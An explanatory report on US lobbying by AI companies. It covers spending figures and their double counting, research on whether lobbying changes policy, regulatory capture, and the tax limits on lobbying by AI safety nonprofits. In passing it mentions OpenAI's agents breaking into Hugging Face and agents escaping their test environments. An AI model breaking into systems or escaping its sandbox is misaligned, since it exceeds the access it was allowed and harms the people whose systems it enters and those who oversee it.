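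In 2024 the three smaller spenders spent little on lobbying. Nvidia spent $640,000 that year, according to Infobae. PowerMap (2026) gives $720,000 for Anthropic and $1.76 million for OpenAI. These totals average $160,000, $180,000 and $440,000 a quarter. The larger companies were already spending close to what they do now. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

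Growth rates therefore make the newer companies look like bigger lobbying spenders than they are. Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) compared the five quarters since Trump took office with the five before, and found that spending rose 494% at Anthropic and 98.5% at OpenAI. But in the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent slightly more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined.

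Meta's total covers lobbying on privacy, encryption and children's online safety as well as AI. Nobody outside the company can tell how it divided the money among these issues, so analysts can only estimate the split. Cato Institute's *Tariffs Don't Drain the Swamp* (2026) made a similar estimate for Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm, by using a formula to divide each client's fees among the issues on that client's report.

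### Why one total came out too high

In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026), the Project On Government Oversight reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. But the amounts that the three companies reported add up to only $5.79 million (2.15 + 2.11 + 1.53).

The different accounting methods cannot explain the $1.7 million gap, although Infobae attributes it to them. The methods affect the amount each company reports, but anyone who adds the same three amounts gets the same total.

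Double counting is the more likely explanation. When a company hires a lobbying firm, the firm files its own report of the fees it earned, and the company must include those fees in its total. Adding up every report that lists Anthropic as the client therefore counts the firms' fees twice. For example, if a company spends $1.5 million on its own staff and $500,000 on outside firms, it reports $2 million and the firms report $500,000, so the reports add up to $2.5 million.

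POGO's growth rate fits this explanation. If spending grew 23% to reach $7.5 million, it was about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The difference is again about $1.7 million, which is consistent with the companies paying outside firms about the same amount in both quarters.

Infobae's totals for Nvidia have the same problem. It reports $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. But according to UA.News, the third quarter was the first in which Nvidia spent more than $2 million, so Nvidia's own reports for the three quarters can't add up to more than $5.4 million (2 + 1.25 + 2.15). Until POGO's figure is reconciled with the companies' reports, $5.8 million is the better number.

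Adding a company's lobbying total to its trade association's can also count money twice, because companies have to include the share of their association dues that pays for lobbying. CBS News describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve chip sales to China, which Teter helped run through the Semiconductor Industry Association. In 2025, the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying and Nvidia spent nearly $5 million. Even with some dollars counted twice, these come to less than $7 million, so the $10.5 million presumably covers a longer period or other spending. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found support for only part of CBS's claim.

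### One report, line by line

Anthropic's report for July to September 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from one of these documents. UA.News, citing The Verge, lists the subjects below.

| Entry | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| About $2.11 million, by the LDA method | The scale of the company's federal lobbying, outside firms included | How much went on safety rules, or what it spent on advertising |
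| AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act | Its lobbyists worked on these provisions | Whether they wanted them stricter, weaker or gone |
| Export controls in the AI Overwatch Act | The company took an interest in this part of the bill | Whether it wanted the controls |
| Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence" | It lobbied on presidential action as well as bills | What it asked for |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | It has a stake in who pays for data centers' electricity | Whether it was willing to pay |
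| Congress and the White House | Its lobbyists contacted both | Whom they met, how often, and what they heard back |

Even a specific phrase can leave it unclear what a company lobbied for. Axios reports that Anthropic lobbied on "export controls" in the second quarter. The company has publicly favored limits on selling advanced chips to China, but in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which forced it to take models offline. Under that single heading, the company may have lobbied both for controls on chips and against controls on its own models.

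OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of advanced models in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing makes it more plausible that the company was responding to the breach but does not confirm it, and OpenAI had already listed cybersecurity as a subject in the first quarter. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the point that neither the amount spent nor the list of subjects reveals a company's position or whether it got what it wanted.

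To find a company's position, a reader has to look at its public statements, its testimony and any draft text that reaches the press. LDA reports are most useful for deciding where to look. If a company publicly welcomes a bill that its lobbyists are working on, it is worth asking congressional offices what changes the lobbyists requested.

### Counting AI lobbyists

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that often criticizes corporate lobbying, estimated from 2025 disclosures that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI (Moore 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). The disclosures don't record hours by topic, so the estimate doesn't show how many lobbyists worked on AI full time, and someone who raised it in one meeting can count the same as someone who worked on nothing else.

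Some of the growth in AI lobbying reflects a change in how companies describe their work. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, analyzed mentions of AI in the disclosures. Truthout reports that defense contractors increasingly attach the term AI to work they were already doing. For example, the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls cited AI in connection with unmanned vessels.

The Financial Times counted more than 500 organizations lobbying on AI in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier and almost double the number in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). By this measure, AI lobbying grew mostly between 2023 and 2024.

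Fortune reports that Issue One, a group that advocates campaign finance reform, counted 307 lobbyists at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026. That is more than one for every two members of Congress. But the count includes all of the companies' lobbyists, even those who work on taxes or copyright.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that clients paid almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. A later analysis, Oprysko (2026), *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, gives more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That would mean about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record the first analysis reported for the end of that year. The two analyses probably counted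 different things, so their figures don't show that spending jumped from $37 million to $53 million in three months.

All these counts include organizations that lobby against AI companies. In 2023, for example, the Recording Industry Association of America lobbied on how AI may use creative works, and AARP, which represents older Americans, lobbied on age discrimination by hiring software.

### Comparing companies with safety groups

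Opponents of AI regulation probably have more money behind them than its supporters do. Moore reports that the lobbyists in Public Citizen's count work overwhelmingly for corporate interests. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, and safety groups have their own donors and lobbyists.

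The imbalance is hard to measure reliably because the published quarterly tallies mostly cover companies. A hypothetical safety group with four lobbyists, each costing $250,000 a year with overhead, would spend $250,000 a quarter. That is about an eighth of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 and about a twenty-fourth of what Meta spent.

A fair comparison would also need to account for differences in accounting methods. A charity that uses Method B includes its state lobbying and its appeals to the public, so its total could look large next to a company's total under Method A. But a group with ten employees who each spend 15% of their time lobbying reports nothing, even though it does as much lobbying as one and a half full-time lobbyists. Safety groups' research and training programs often don't count as lobbying, nor do companies' research and much of their public relations.

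### Companies that want different things

Totals for "AI industry lobbying" often combine spending by companies that want opposing policies. For example, Nvidia and Anthropic both lobby on chip export controls, but Anthropic has supported limits on sales to China, while Nvidia has fought restrictions that would shrink its customer base.

The companies agree more on other subjects. Major AI companies generally prefer a single federal standard to separate state rules, according to Bloomberg Government. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that they are trying to prevent tougher regulation and to shape the rules on data centers and testing advanced models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that they also want government policies that help them grow.

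A company can support one safety rule and oppose another. Anthropic's draft bill includes a reporting duty for outside evaluators like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but not that act's emergency orders. A member of Congress who heard only that the company supports federal safety legislation might wrongly expect it to accept both provisions.

OpenAI's request for antitrust protection is harder to classify. In the third quarter, its lobbyists discussed protecting companies that share information with competitors. Such a rule could let developers warn each other about a dangerous failure without fear of a lawsuit, but it could also protect them if they coordinated in ways that hurt customers. Which effect was larger would depend on what information the rule covered and who could see it.

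## What lobbying changes: the evidence

Spending totals don't show whether lobbying changes policy. Political scientists and economists have studied that question for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. They have found that most lobbying campaigns fail to change policy and that a group's budget is a poor guide to whether it will succeed, yet companies keep hiring lobbyists and appear to profit from them. Two things help explain these findings: the work lobbyists do from day to day, and how small a change in a bill's chances can repay their fees.

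### Three accounts of how lobbying works

The best-known account treats lobbying as an *exchange*, in which a company gives a legislator campaign money and gets a vote in return. Another treats it as *persuasion*, in which lobbyists change legislators' minds by telling them things they don't know, such as what a bill would cost or how voters in their district feel about it. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to change minds.

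| Account | What the lobbyist supplies | Whom the lobbyist should contact most |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Campaign money, or the prospect of it | Legislators whose votes are in play and cheap to change |
| Persuasion | Information | Undecided legislators, and allies whom the other side might win over |
| Subsidy | Research, draft text, vote counts, labor | Committed allies, above all those with power over the bill |

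Lobbyists concentrate on their allies, avoid their enemies and seldom approach undecided legislators. Researchers have reported this pattern since the 1960s. The exchange and persuasion accounts don't easily explain it, because a company gains little by buying or arguing for a vote it already has. Some defenders of the persuasion account answer that lobbyists visit allies to keep the other side from converting them. That would explain visits to wavering allies, but lobbyists also spend a lot of time with their firmest supporters.

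The exchange account has other problems. No court will enforce a deal to trade money for votes, so either side can cheat. The sums also look too small. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study of farm bills which estimated that farm groups won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Congressional offices also regularly meet with think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to offer, and sometimes seek them out.

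In the subsidy account of lobbying, legislators' offices are short of time. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month for legislation and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist writes a speech that saves the office 10 hours. If the office divides those hours the way it divides the rest of its time, only 2 go to AI. An office that already spends 70% of its time on AI would put 7 of the 10 toward it. The lobbyist therefore gets more out of helping the strongest ally.

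Lobbyists usually offer help that an office can use only if its own staff also work on the issue, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. If a safety group supplies an hour of drafting for every hour an aide spends on an audit bill, the aide's 20 hours produce 40 hours of work. If the office then moves another 10 hours to AI because each hour now produces more, the bill gets 60 hours of work and the office's other issues lose 10. This help is most useful to committee leaders, who can turn the extra work into amendments and scheduled votes.

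Much of the lobbying on AI subsidizes the work of legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. The draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices saves an aide a lot of work, but only if the aide's boss already wants that type of bill. A safety group that explains to the FRONTIER Act's sponsors why "loss of control" needs a definition is also helping allies.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds. They expect this when a legislator has weak views, a public vote will decide the issue and the outcome is uncertain, and they think these conditions seldom occur together. Weak views are probably more common on AI than on taxes or abortion, because few members of Congress had a position on frontier models three years ago. But AI safety bills rarely reach a vote, so the other two conditions are usually unmet.

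Campaigns aimed at the public can matter without changing any votes. Hall and Deardorff predict that when more constituents care about an issue, a friendly legislator will work harder on it and a hostile one will put less effort into opposition, because voters could trace any resulting harm to her. A committee chair who still opposes audits might then do less to stop an audit bill.

Under the subsidy account, looking for corruption is a less useful way to judge whether lobbying is fair, because a legislator can follow her own convictions on every issue and still spend most of her time on the issues whose advocates can afford lobbyists.

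### What donors get

The best evidence on access comes from an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organization, CREDO, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members from their districts, all of whom had given money to campaigns. CREDO told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and didn't mention it to the others.

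Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The offices that learned about the donations were chosen at random, so the difference can't be explained by donors living in friendlier districts or asking for meetings more politely. Small donations were enough to have this effect. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), the researchers note that the visitors were ordinary donors whom the offices didn't know, and suggest that large donors get a hearing much more easily.

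Even so, most of the donors probably didn't meet anyone senior. In an early version of the results, quoted by Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices offered ordinary constituents a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, so a rate several times higher for donors is still low. The experiment also didn't test why donors did better. According to ThinkProgress, the researchers said that officials may hope to raise money from donors, or may just expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote.

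Getting a meeting is also far from getting a law passed. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a donation mainly gives a lobbyist more chances to help a legislator who already agrees, so it would affect how hard she works on the issue but seldom how she votes.

### Former officials as lobbyists

Many lobbyists used to work in Congress or the executive branch, a career path known as the *revolving door*. Clients might hire them for their expertise or their connections, and it is hard to tell which, because a former Senate aide usually has both.

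Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the value of connections from the value of expertise by looking at lobbyists whose former boss left the Senate. Their revenue fell immediately by an average of 24%, and the drop lasted. A senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy, so the drop is a fair measure of what the connection was worth. It was larger when the senator had held more powerful committee seats. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), it also appeared when senators left unexpectedly, so lobbyists winding down their business ahead of a planned retirement can't explain it.

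Connections also shape which subjects lobbyists take on. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that when a politician moves to a new committee, the lobbyists connected to that politician start lobbying on the new committee's subjects. A farm policy lobbyist may start lobbying on AI because a friend in the House has joined the Energy and Commerce Committee. The study also identified a group of specialists to whom politicians of both parties listen, but clients paid a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise.

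Both studies measure what lobbyists earn or whom they contact, and clients may overestimate what a connection can do for them. Still, if the results also apply to a change of party control, former aides to Maria Cantwell will be worth more to AI companies in January, when she is likely to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz, and his former aides will be worth less.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that a top aide to Chuck Schumer became a public policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed AI forums. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and one of the world's largest technology companies, so it might have had two seats anyway. One expert interviewed for the paper expected more people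 to move between government and industry once AI rules are in force. A company's survival could then depend on how an agency interprets one line of law, and the people who wrote the first rules would have many useful connections.

### How often lobbying changes policy

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and three other political scientists, is the largest study of lobbying and outcomes. They chose 98 issues by asking lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010). The sample therefore included obscure issues as well as famous ones. AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block* reports that they went through 20,000 lobbying reports, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

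About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. According to a review by the Cato Institute, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, both for individual groups and for whole coalitions. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

The 60% figure includes issues where one side wanted no change, so that side won. The 5% figure measures how well resources predicted success across the 98 issues. It doesn't mean that money changes a group's chance of winning by five percentage points, or that a group with no money would do almost as well.

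There are good reasons to expect a weak relationship even if money matters. Existing law already reflects decades of influence by wealthy groups, so the remaining fights are over changes those groups couldn't easily get or stop. The sample also leaves out issues that no lobbyist worked on. According to the Cato Institute's review, the researchers believe that money lets a group take part but doesn't guarantee a win, and that the concerns of the poor don't appear on Congress's agenda at all.

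### Why spending and outcomes can't simply be correlated

Companies spend most when they expect to lose something, which can make effective lobbying look useless or even counterproductive. The table gives an invented example of two AI bills that the industry opposes.

| | Chance of passing with no lobbying | Industry spending against it | Chance after lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill ordering a study | 10% | $1 million | 8% |
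| Bill requiring audits | 60% | $10 million | 40% |

In this example, lobbying cut the audit bill's chances by a third, but a researcher could easily conclude that industry money doesn't stop bills. The researcher can see the spending and, with enough such bills, how often each kind passes, and the bills that drew ten times the spending pass five times as often. Getting the right answer would also require the first column, which nobody can observe.

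Opposing lobbyists can also cancel each other out. If Nvidia and the supporters of chip controls each move a bill's chances by ten points in opposite directions, its chances don't change, but they would have if only one side had lobbied. Federal disclosures also don't break spending down by bill, so researchers can't reliably determine how much was spent on each one.

The outcome is hard to measure too. Researchers often use floor votes because they are public, but Hall and Deardorff point out that comparing votes with lobbying contacts will understate the effect of lobbying if it works mostly through the effort of allies. Floor votes also miss changes made earlier, such as when a lobbyist gets a committee to narrow a definition in a bill without changing anyone's vote.

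In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors added the "single incident" wording. To credit a company's lobbyists with the change, a researcher would need the company's request, its date, and some sign that the sponsors' staff were not already planning it. Showing that a change benefits a company is not enough, because staff could have made it to win over a colleague or because they thought it was better law.

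### Small changes and large returns

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) tries to get around these problems by modeling how companies decide what to spend. The study covers all federal energy legislation in the 110th Congress (2007–2008) and the energy industry's lobbying on it. In the model, companies and groups with different stakes choose their spending to raise or lower a policy's chance of becoming law. Kang estimated that the spending had a real but very small effect on that chance, yet lobbying still returned more than 130% on average.

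Both results can be true. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a provision with a 10% chance of becoming law, and it spends $2 million on lobbying to raise that chance to 10.5%.

expected gain = 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million

Subtracting the $2 million cost leaves an expected profit of $3 million, a return of 150%. Yet if the company ran 200 such campaigns, lobbying would change the result in only about one. Someone who studied a few of these campaigns would probably find no effect, even though the expected profit justifies continuing to fund them.

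The example also shows why lobbying budgets look small compared with what is at stake. A second $2 million might raise the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 million in expectation, so the company would stop after the first $2 million. An average return of over 130% therefore doesn't mean that AI companies would earn the same rate on the extra money if they doubled their spending.

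The benefits of a safety law, by contrast, are spread across the public. If an audit requirement would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 340 million Americans, each person's share is about $3. Raising the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point is then worth about a cent and a half to each of them. Spending $2 million on lobbying to do this would bring the public $5 million in expected benefit. But no individual has a financial reason to contribute, so the lobbying happens only if donors pay for other people's benefit.

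Kang's estimates leave out some of what lobbying may do. In a summary of the research, Kang (2015) notes that powerful groups' presence in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda, and leaves the effect of lobbying on the content of bills to future work. The estimates also assume that companies choose their spending sensibly. Energy companies in 2007 had long experience of federal regulation, but some AI companies have had Washington offices for only a few years and may be spending far too much or too little.

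### Who gains when nothing happens

In most fights over AI safety, the side that wants no new rule has the advantage. Suppose a bill must get past five independent obstacles, with a 50% chance at each. Its overall chance is about 3% (0.5⁵). A supporter who raises the odds at one obstacle to 75% lifts the overall chance to only 4.7%, while an opponent can kill the bill by winning at any one of the five, and can pick the easiest. Real obstacles are not independent, since a popular bill does better at all of them, but opponents still have the advantage.

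Research on the 2009 climate bill, which passed the House and died in the Senate, supports the same conclusion. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. This is only one bill, but like an AI safety bill, it would have imposed costs on large companies to protect against future harm.

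Safety advocates have the advantage when companies need a new statute. State AI laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them, so a company that wants a single federal standard has to win in both chambers. Safety advocates need to block the bill only once, as they and many others did in the 99 to 1 Senate vote of July 2025. Each new state law also makes federal preemption more valuable to companies, which may lead them to accept federal requirements in exchange. A safety group with a small budget might therefore gain more in Congress by helping to pass a law in a large state than by hiring another federal lobbyist.

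Congressional inaction has different effects in other parts of AI policy. CAISI's supporters need Congress to act, because the office loses the money to test models if no spending bill for it passes. The Commerce Department can loosen or tighten chip export rules without Congress, so if Congress passes no statute, the decision stays with the administration and the people who can influence it.

A safety law can also weaken without any change to its text. The Commerce Department could not lower the FRONTIER Act's computation threshold. If new methods let companies train equally capable models with less computation, safety advocates would need a new statute to cover models that fell below the threshold, and the companies would again benefit from delay.

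### Regulatory capture in AI policy

*Regulatory capture* usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to govern it. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that a policy outcome go against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers caused it. By this definition, a law that AI companies like isn't necessarily capture, and neither is a large lobbying effort that fails.

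Researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence they had.

In his classic theory of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies want strict rules because rules keep new competitors out. This theory underlies the common charge that large AI developers support licensing to protect themselves from start-ups. Only three of the interviews covered this use of regulation, and most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. One expert argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. Another said that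 AI companies were not seeking such barriers because they had not yet made their products pay. That reason is less persuasive now that the leading developers have large commercial businesses.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. It means shaping which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. The experts' examples included warnings that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for legislation. A current or former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, where they know far more than anyone else in the room.

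Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control over information in 9. Only 4 experts named donations and gifts as important at the time, but the interviews took place before the AI industry set up its largest super PACs.

These counts show what well-placed observers noticed, which is useful because so much lobbying is private, but they don't measure how much each channel changed policy. The sample was also small and partly chosen for convenience. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers.

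More recent work disagrees about what to do. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that regulators will depend on dominant companies for expertise, so hasty regulation could give those companies more power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, could also capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect their jobs.

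The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a good reason to give it its own technical staff and to limit who can lobby it in private. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, because companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation, which is what most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared.

Some of this influence leaves a public record, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider the comments it receives before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. It uses language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

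After adjusting for comment length, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture information through public comments alone.

The number of citations is an imperfect measure of influence, since one page of a company's unpublished test results could matter more to an agency than fifty footnotes. Tran and colleagues also review research on other subjects which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In another study they review, which covered 854 rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies also have other ways to reach an agency. CBS News reported that Nvidia's general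 counsel spoke to senior officials several times a day. If that is accurate, the company had little need to make its case in a public comment.

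## How AI safety groups raise money and what they may spend it on

The tax code limits charities' attempts to influence legislation, such as asking a senator to vote for an audit bill. A charity can send an agency unlimited comments in favor of stricter AI rules, because agency rules aren't legislation. Most AI safety groups are tax-exempt nonprofits, so this distinction affects both what they do and who will pay for it.

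### Charities, social welfare groups and foundations

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on bills | Limited | Unlimited | Taxed heavily enough to rule it out |
| Election work | None | Some, if it isn't the group's main activity | None |
| Can donors deduct their gifts? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service (2010) describes the rules for 501(c)(4) groups and notes that trade associations, under section 501(c)(6), have the same freedom. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) describes the ban on election work by charities.

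A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It can't earmark a grant for lobbying without paying a tax on it, but it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. It can also fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work, such as research, if it supervises how the group spends the money. Many foundations don't fund 501(c)(4)s at all.

The tax deduction also favors charities. If it saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs her $650,000. A 501(c)(4) would receive only $650,000 at the same cost to her, so it would have to do about 54% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

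### The 501(h) formula

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a test that Venable's *Lobbying* (2026) calls vague. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit depends on *exempt purpose expenditures*, which are roughly what the charity spends on its mission. For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives this formula, where E is the charity's spending:

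limit = $225,000 + 5% × (E − $1,500,000)

A charity that spends $4 million a year may therefore spend $350,000 on lobbying, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million of its spending plus 5% of the remaining $2.5 million. Section 4911 of the tax code caps *grass-roots lobbying*, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill, at a quarter of that limit. Here the cap is $87,500, which counts toward the $350,000.

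| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% |
| $4 million | $350,000 | 8.75% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

The limit never rises above $1 million, so a large charity can spend only a small part of its budget on lobbying. A lobbyist who costs $250,000 a year would use up more than two-thirds of the $4 million charity's allowance.

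If that charity spent $450,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $100,000 over its limit, or $25,000. According to the IRS, its exemption would be at risk only if its lobbying spending averaged more than 150% of either limit over four years, which for total lobbying is $525,000 a year. A charity still judged by the vague test gets less warning before it loses its exemption. If it loses the exemption for lobbying too much, it can owe 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and the IRS can charge managers who knowingly approved the spending another 5%.

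### Why research mostly doesn't count

For a charity that has chosen the 501(h) limit, a communication with a legislator or aide is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. *Specific legislation* includes bills that have been introduced and specific proposals that the charity supports or opposes. A briefing on how AI agents escape their test environments is therefore not lobbying. Emailing an aide to ask them to back the FRONTIER Act is lobbying, and so is handing over a draft bill and recommending it.

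Treasury regulations also don't count *nonpartisan analysis, study or research* as lobbying, even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill. The analysis must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and it can't go only to people on one side or directly tell readers to contact their legislators. A charity could spend $300,000 on a report concluding that Congress should require audits, and publish it, without using any of its lobbying allowance. Answering a congressional committee's written request for technical advice doesn't count against the allowance either.

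These rules make research easier to fund than lobbying. A foundation can pay for research without tax problems, an individual donor can deduct the gift, and the charity can do as much of it as it wants. Lobbying has none of these advantages unless it fits within a charity's allowance. But a charity can do a lot of useful work with congressional staff before it uses up that allowance, so the tax code doesn't fully explain why donors prefer research.

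### The groups in Washington

In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed that year, reviewed publicly listed grants and the main groups. The three groups in the table are 501(c)(4)s.

| Group | Publicly listed funders | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Research and lobbying on current harms and catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted biological attacks |
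| Encode | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | State and federal bills, including provisions for the NDAA |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Chip security, such as checks on where exported chips are, and more capacity to enforce export controls |

Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute, which runs its own lobbying arm, received a very large donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

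ControlAI, a nonprofit that started in Britain, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. PauseAI US wants a global treaty banning it and had more than 15 local groups in 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI mainly warns the public about AI's dangers. Its sister organization, Alliance for Secure AI Action, does political work.

Current budgets are hard to compare because nonprofits report their spending to the IRS after the year ends. Groups that use the calendar year don't have to file for 2026 until May 2027. The former employee's best guess was that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent each year on all AI safety work went to direct advocacy. The guess is very rough, with a 90% range of 1% to 15% of the total, and it predates Anthropic's donations to Public First, a political group that supports AI safeguards. By comparison, Meta alone spent more than $26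 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

Groups that favor lighter regulation use the same legal forms. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), campaigns for a single national AI law. It is linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposes many state technology laws in legislatures and in court. Libertarian think tanks such as the Cato Institute are charities, so they face the same lobbying limits as a safety charity. Companies get no tax advantage from lobbying through an association, because they can't deduct the part of their dues that pays for it.

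### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 to lobby Congress for binding AI safety law. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, told the center's story in a seven-post series in 2025, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The center was a 501(c)(4) and took no money from industry.

The center's main product was a model bill, first published in April 2024. The bill required private audits of the most advanced AI models and set up a small government office that could block a model's release if an audit was inadequate. It also included emergency powers and tougher liability rules. The center rewrote the bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on the new office.

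According to Green-Lowe, the center held 406 meetings with congressional offices, ran 20 events and made 46 media appearances in under two years, with an average staff of about six. In February 2025 the center brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to show aides what dangerous AI systems could do. It also submitted 15 proposals for the NDAA and the spending bills.

These are mostly measures of effort. The strongest claim about results is that three offices accepted the center's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power or keeping its officials financially independent. Green-Lowe didn't name the offices because naming them would have broken their trust, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills became law. He argued that this was normal in an unproductive Congress and that the center's real purpose was to have a bill and trusted relationships ready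 for a crisis.

In 2024, several donors wrote the center six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025, its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others declined to fund it. The center needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000 left.

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), which made it harder to rescue. Green-Lowe thought a charity could have done about 40% of the center's work, but the IRS had not yet approved the companion charity he was setting up. Manifund, a charity that passes on donations, was willing to commit at least $50,000 from its limited budget for 501(c)(4)s, but wasn't sure it could provide the $400,000 the center hoped for. In June the center stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It said that restarting would take about $150,000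 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

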